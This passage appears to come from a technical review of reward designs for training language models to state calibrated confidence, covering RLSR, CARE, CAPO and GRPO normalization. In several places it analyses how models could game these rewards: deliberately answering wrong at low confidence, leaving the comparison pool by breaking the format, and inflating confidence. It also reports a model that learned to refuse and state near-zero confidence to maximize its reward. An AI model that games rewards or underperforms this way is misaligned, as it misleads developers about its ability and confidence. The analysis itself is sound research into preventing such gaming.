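Adding a modest bonus of 1 for each right answer would greatly change RLSR's incentives. Being right would be worth about 1 at the bottom of the pool and 16.8 at the top, so the ratio between them would fall from 12,000 to 17. The bonus would also reduce the incentive to give up on hard questions. In a large pool with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, an honestly ranked answer with a success probability of 0.25 has an expected RLSR reward of −0.14, while a deliberate error ranked at the bottom loses almost nothing. With the bonus, the honest attempt has an expected reward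 of 0.11. By the same calculation, a bonus of 1 is just large enough to make an honest attempt worthwhile at every success probability in this pool. Luo and colleagues did not test such a bonus, and a pool with a different mix of questions might need a larger one.

A larger bonus for correctness also leaves the rest of the reward with less influence on confidence. But rewards for correctness and confidence can coexist, since CARE's coverage rewards improved the ranking with only a fifth of the weight of correctness.

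### Shielding the answer

A developer can also keep the confidence reward from influencing the answer. ORCE, the method by Li and colleagues, does this by training confidence only on answers that are already fixed.

Training accuracy first and confidence second does not achieve this if the second stage can still change the answers. *Confidence Before Answering*, by a different group (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), trains models to state a confidence before they answer. The confidence reward is highest when this number matches the share of the model's sampled answers to the question that are right. The researchers trained one model on accuracy for one pass through the data and then on the confidence reward alone for another. Its responses became much shorter while its confidence reward rose. When asked for a missing coordinate in a simple vector problem, it stated a confidence of 0.003 and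 said that it needed more context. A model that always refuses has a success rate of exactly 0, which is easy to predict. A ranking reward without a correctness term could fail in the same way, though the reward in this experiment was not a ranking reward.

CoCA trains answers and confidence at the same time, but applies the correctness reward only to the words of the answer and the confidence reward only to the stated number. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) similarly uses one signal for the reasoning and another for the confidence.

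The comparison in *Confidence Before Answering* suggests that the correctness reward does the most to keep the model from giving up on hard questions. When both rewards applied to the whole response, accuracy did not collapse. The model was right on 52.8% of mathematics questions, against 49.9% with separate rewards, and accuracy on programming and factual questions was almost the same either way. Separating the rewards mainly helped the model's confidence carry over to new subjects. On programming questions, AUROC was 0.74 with separate rewards and 0.52 without.

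Applying the confidence reward only to the stated confidence does not fully shield the answer when one model produces both, because the update changes parameters that the model also uses to answer. This separation can also leave the confidence uninformative, as happened when Damani and colleagues applied the Brier reward only to the self-assessment. No published version of RLSR or CARE uses this separation, although a developer could apply the rank-based part of either reward to the confidence alone.

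A third approach removes the opportunity to fail on purpose by using a different kind of confidence. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) measures confidence by the average log-probability of the words in a response. Its method, CAPO, compares right and wrong responses to the same question and trains on a smooth approximation of AUROC. Every right response gets a positive advantage and every wrong one a negative advantage. The advantages are largest where a wrong response is more probable than a right one. Raising confidence in a right response means making the model more likely to write it, so training that improves the ranking also improves the answers.

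CAPO also excludes correct responses to which the original model assigns low probability, since these may be lucky guesses, and wrong responses to which it assigns very high probability, since these may contain only a small slip. The first exclusion could also discard unusual but sound solutions to hard problems. Still, on six sets of mathematics problems, Wang and colleagues report better ranking than ordinary GRPO and comparable or better accuracy. Training a model to rank responses does not have to reduce accuracy, at least when it compares only responses to the same question.

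## How the comparison pool changes the reward

Under a ranking reward, the same answer with the same confidence can earn different amounts, depending on which other questions are in the batch. The designer therefore has to decide how large the pool should be and which answers to include.

### One answer in an easy pool and a hard pool

The table gives the reward, calculated from the published formulas, for a right answer with a confidence of 0.7 in two pools of six answers. In the easy pool, the other five answers are all right, with confidences of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.5. In the hard pool, one other answer is right, with a confidence of 0.9, and four are wrong, with confidences of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2.

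| Reward | Easy pool | Hard pool |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RLSR | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| CARE's coverage reward | +0.04 | −0.04 |

RLSR gives a higher reward in the hard pool because the answer ranks third instead of fifth. CARE's reward changes sign because the threshold is higher there. In the easy pool, a user can accept all six answers at any tolerance, so the threshold is 0.5. In the hard pool, accepting more than the first answer means an error rate of at least 33%, which exceeds all seven of CARE's tolerances, so the threshold is 0.9.

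GRPO compares each reward only with other rewards for the same question, so the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers matters more than their absolute level. Under RLSR, that gap is 0.73 in the easy pool and 1.90 in the hard pool, so the same question has about 2.6 times as much influence on training when it happens to be pooled with harder questions.

### When the comparison helps

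Holmström argued that comparing workers helps an employer when it filters out a shock that affects them all. An unusually hard batch resembles such a shock, but GRPO already removes a question's difficulty by subtracting the average reward for that question. Ranking across questions is meant to teach the model to reflect difficulty in its confidence, because a user who applies one threshold to many questions needs lower confidence on the harder ones.

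The comparison is useful because it cancels out shifts that affect all the model's answers during training. An untrained model may state a confidence of 0.8 or more for nearly every answer and spread its confidences out later. Rodriguez and Rohrbach recompute CARE's thresholds from current answers, so the thresholds stay within the range the model uses.

Chance differences between batches only add noise. Suppose a question deserves more confidence than 80% of all training questions, and all its rollouts state the same confidence. In a large pool, its RLSR weight would be 1.61. In a batch of 48 questions, the share of other questions that rank below it typically varies by about 6 percentage points either way, which gives weights between roughly 1.35 and 1.95. With 16 questions, the range is about 1.2 to 2.3. Sampling more rollouts per question barely reduces this noise, because it adds no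 new questions.

CARE's strict tolerances are especially sensitive to pool size. In a pool of 32, one error is more than 3% of the answers, so tolerances of 0% and 1% give the same threshold. In a pool of 384, a 1% tolerance allows one error once the user accepts 100 answers.

A larger pool also makes the zero-error threshold harder for the same model to meet. If 1% of a model's most confident answers are wrong and errors are independent, a set of 100 such answers has a 37% chance of containing no errors, but a set of 600 has only a 0.2% chance.

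### Pool size in RLSR

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with five combinations of questions per step and rollouts per question. The table gives AURC, where lower is better.

| Questions | Rollouts each | Pool | HotpotQA | Mathematics | Other new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 32 | 1,536 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 32 | 512 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
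| 48 | 16 | 768 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 32 | 16 | 512 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

With 32 rollouts per question, cutting the batch from 48 questions to 16 hardly affected results on HotpotQA. Average AURC on the six test sets with other kinds of questions worsened from 0.41 to 0.48, almost entirely because of mathematics.

Luo and colleagues suspect that forgetting explains why training with the ranking reward gets worse with smaller batches. With a fixed amount of training data, smaller batches mean more updates. On 20,000 questions, a batch of 48 gives about 417 updates and a batch of 16 gives 1,250. The training also had no penalty for drifting away from the original model. Luo and colleagues did not test whether RLCR or correctness-only training also gets worse with smaller batches.

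The paper's table fits this explanation only in part. The two runs with 32 questions per step made the same number of updates, but AURC on mathematics was 0.49 with 32 rollouts per question and 0.39 with 16. Going from 32 questions to 16 doubled the number of updates again but added only 0.01. Noise from a small pool doesn't explain the pattern either, since the two runs with pools of 512 gave 0.50 and 0.39. Differences between individual training runs may account for much of it, and repeating each run would test this.

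### Pool size in CARE

Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained models on mathematics and varied the pool much more widely. Their smallest pool held the 32 answers sampled for one question. The next two held the current answers from one graphics processor (12 questions) and from all six (72 questions). The two largest also kept answers from earlier updates.

| Pool | C@5, mathematics | AURC, mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics | C@5, other kinds | AURC, other kinds |
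|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.0% | 19.9% | 72.6% | 0.0% | 46.3% |
| 384 | 42.4% | 12.5% | 73.1% | 15.9% | 37.7% |
| 2,304 | 28.7% | 13.3% | 71.9% | 18.2% | 34.3% |
| 5,000 (buffer) | 0.0% | 24.3% | 73.7% | 0.0% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 (buffer) | 0.0% | 33.9% | 73.3% | 0.8% | 41.0% |

They attribute the failure of the smallest pool to unstable thresholds. Its AURC on mathematics was about the same as for CARE without the coverage reward (19.3%), so the coverage reward apparently contributed nothing. But this pool was also the only one limited to a single question, so it could not teach the model to give harder questions lower confidence. Testing a pool of 32 answers to 32 different questions would separate the two explanations.

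The choice between pools of 384 and 2,304 is less clear. On mathematics, the smaller pool did better at a 5% tolerance and the larger one did slightly better at 10%. On other subjects, the larger pool had a lower AURC and higher accuracy. Each size was run only once, so these differences may be due to chance.

The buffers did badly. At 73.3% accuracy, a random order has an expected AURC of 26.7%, so the model trained with the largest buffer ranked its mathematics answers worse than chance. Rodriguez and Rohrbach think the old answers no longer represented the model's abilities and confidence. The age of those answers depends on how the buffer was filled. The six processors together produce 2,304 answers per update, so a shared buffer of 5,000 would span just over two updates, while a separate buffer of that size for each processor would span 13.

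The rewards for varied confidence may have made things worse, since they also use the pool. With a buffer, a model earns more for stating confidences it rarely used a few updates ago, until the buffer catches up. This could keep its confidences changing without improving their order. Testing this would require computing the variety rewards from current answers and using old answers only for the thresholds.

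### Leaving the pool

CARE excludes badly formatted responses from the pool because a program cannot reliably read their answer and confidence. The model could therefore keep a confident error from counting towards the threshold by breaking the format, and excluding that error can help other answers.

In the earlier example with ten answers, removing the wrong answer at 0.80 lowers the zero-error threshold from 0.85 to 0.70. The reward for the right answer at 0.75 then rises from −0.01 to +0.0025.

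Under the published weights, a response can't score higher by breaking the required format to leave the comparison pool. If an excluded response earns none of the confidence rewards, it avoids a loss of at most 0.3 (0.1 each for coverage, entropy and uniqueness) but gives up the format reward of 0.5. Even the worst well-formatted response therefore scores 0.2 higher than an excluded one. If a developer set the format weight below 0.3, some responses would score higher by being excluded.

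RLSR lets a model avoid a large penalty for a wrong answer without breaking the format. A wrong answer alone at the bottom of the pool reduces the reward by only 1/1,536, whereas breaking the format reduces it by 1.

There is no published evidence that a model has learned to leave the pool. Luo and colleagues found that the format reward came close to its maximum early in training under every method they compared, whereas a model that was learning to leave the pool would have a low format reward.

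Responses can also drop out of the pool by accident. Gemma 4 E2B often reached the length limit in its CARE runs. On HotpotQA, it did so in 14.9% of responses over the first 50 updates, compared with 1.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. The model states its confidence at the end, so a response cut off at the limit usually doesn't include it. If hard questions lead to longer reasoning, the remaining pool is easier than the batch, and its thresholds are too low.

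### How GRPO makes every reward relative

GRPO also makes per-answer rewards relative to those of other rollouts for the same question. Under RLCR, a right answer with a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.84. If the other three rollouts are right with a confidence of 0.9, the answer's advantage is −0.11 and training discourages it. If they are wrong with a confidence of 0.6, its advantage is +0.90.

This does not distort the incentive on average, because the other rollouts earn the same under RLCR whatever this one does.

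With a ranking reward, one response can change the rewards of the others, so that argument fails. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove what happens when the pool consists of the K rollouts for one question. The expected update then follows

own reward − (1/(K − 1)) × total reward of the other rollouts,

whereas maximizing the group's total reward would require adding the others' rewards in full. GRPO therefore favours a response that lowers the rewards of its neighbours.

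With 32 rollouts, the factor is 1/31. By the same argument, in a pool that covers many questions, the factor is still 1/31 for rollouts of the same question and zero for all other answers. The extra benefit from harming rollouts of the same question is therefore small, and RLSR's main problem is still that it ignores harm to other questions.

Gao and colleagues also tested a remedy, which credits each rollout with its contribution to the group's reward. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, with a reward for matching the real distribution of answers. With two rollouts per question, GRPO made the model give the majority answer almost every time, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. With the remedy, the error fell to 0.08. With eight rollouts, the error was 0.18 with GRPO and 0.08 with the remedy. The difference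 reward for AURC derived earlier is the same kind of reward, so this result makes it more promising, although the experiment tested variety in answers, not confidence.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's optional division by the standard deviation can do more harm than subtracting the average, even to per-answer rewards. Under Kalai's scoring rule, for example, a higher confidence target t means a larger penalty for errors, and declining to answer earns 0. Suppose two of four rollouts are wrong and two decline to answer.

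| Target | Penalty | Advantage of a wrong answer, with division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1 | −4.5 |

With the division, a wrong answer has the same advantage at both targets, so the update doesn't penalize errors more at 0.9. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals can preserve the difference between targets, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. With the division restored in the paper's method, the model declined about equally often at targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

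Without the division, groups with large rewards can dominate the update. With the original penalties, the refusal rate fluctuated sharply during training. Multiplying all rewards by 1 − t stabilized the rate, but the model no longer distinguished between the targets. The final method starts with the original penalties and gradually introduces the scaling. RLSR's steep rank weights create a similar imbalance.

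Bereket and Leskovec traced the overconfidence to this division. The overconfidence reinforces itself because the error is negligible while a model's stated probabilities are widely spread, but grows as they cluster together. Two other training algorithms, PPO and RLOO, do not use this division and produced well-calibrated models in the same experiments. Accuracy was nearly identical in all cases, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem.

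With more than two possible outcomes, the reward can distort probabilities in ways other than overconfidence. Under the formula in *AlphaBet*, the update pushes each outcome's probability towards a value proportional to its true probability divided by the spread of scores when that outcome occurs. Suppose the true probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, and scores vary twice as much when the first outcome occurs as when either of the others does. The update then pushes towards 33%, 40% and 27%, which makes the second outcome look most likely.

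The division also changes which questions matter most. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the effect for a plain correctness reward and large groups. A small improvement on a question the model gets right 5% of the time counts 2.3 times as much as the same improvement on one it gets right half the time.

For confidence rewards, the evidence mostly favours leaving out the division. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) also reports that Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.06 higher on the paper's measure of faithful uncertainty when trained without it. Some researchers still defend the division, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* cites two papers from 2026 that credit it with more stable or more efficient training.

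### Questions unlike those in training

A pure ranking reward trains a model to judge how an answer ranks among the training answers. If users ask harder questions, the deployer may need a new threshold, like the one Luo and colleagues chose for the medical exam.

Changing the confidence threshold cannot correct a ranking across subjects that the model never learned. Suppose a model answers arithmetic and medical questions equally often, but each training batch covered only one subject. In each subject, it states 0.9 confidence for the half of its answers most likely to be correct and 0.4 for the rest. The probabilities of success for these two halves are 0.99 and 0.9 in arithmetic, and 0.6 and 0.3 in medicine. The model therefore states lower confidence for arithmetic answers with a 0.9 chance of being correct than for medical answers with a 0.6 chance.

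Confidence ranks the answers perfectly within each subject. But when a confidence threshold of 0.9 is used across subjects, half of all the answers are accepted and 20.5% of those are wrong. Accepting all the arithmetic answers and none of the medical ones would also accept half, with only 5.5% wrong. A training pool should therefore mix subjects as users will.

The published experiments don't test a single confidence threshold on questions from mixed subjects. Luo et al. and Rodriguez and Rohrbach both trained on one subject at a time and computed AURC separately for each test set before averaging. Their results for new subjects therefore show how well a model orders answers within a subject, and a single threshold across subjects could work much worse.

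### Fixed pools and fixed thresholds

One apparent remedy is to rank every new answer against a stored set of answers. This removes the noise between batches and the competition between new answers, but it increases the reward gained by exaggerating.

In the earlier pool with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, raising all the weaker answers to a confidence of 0.9 cut the average RLSR reward from 0.71 to 0.50. If the answers were compared with a stored pool of honest answers instead, the stronger answers would lose nothing and the average would rise from 0.71 to 0.85, so the model as a whole would gain by exaggerating.

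A better version would store the questions and have the current model answer them again at each update. The difficulty of the pool would stay the same, the answers would never be out of date, and a general inflation of confidence would raise the reference confidences too. It would need extra computation, and a single answer would still gain by overtaking a better one. Neither research group tried it.

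A reward can use fixed probability thresholds instead of a comparison pool. RLCR already weights all thresholds equally, but a designer can give strict ones more weight. If all the weight goes to thresholds between 0.9 and 1, the small penalty for stating 0.95 when an answer's success probability is 0.99 becomes ten times larger. This partly answers the complaint that per-answer rewards neglect strict users, but the model would then need a separate reward for correctness to keep trying on less certain questions.

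The threshold can also go in the prompt, as in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. On competition mathematics, that paper's trained model responded to targets in steps of 0.01, and its accuracy on the questions it answered generally met the target.

Fixed targets were much less reliable on unfamiliar facts. The 4-billion-parameter version, trained on mathematics and HotpotQA, fell short of its targets by an average of 1 percentage point on HotpotQA and 38 points on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions. RLCR with an external threshold had a similar shortfall on SimpleQA-Verified, 40 points.

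Whichever reward a developer uses, they therefore need to test the model again on questions with known answers when the subject changes. The test needs a fair number of accepted answers, because even with 200 of them and a true error rate of 5%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points.
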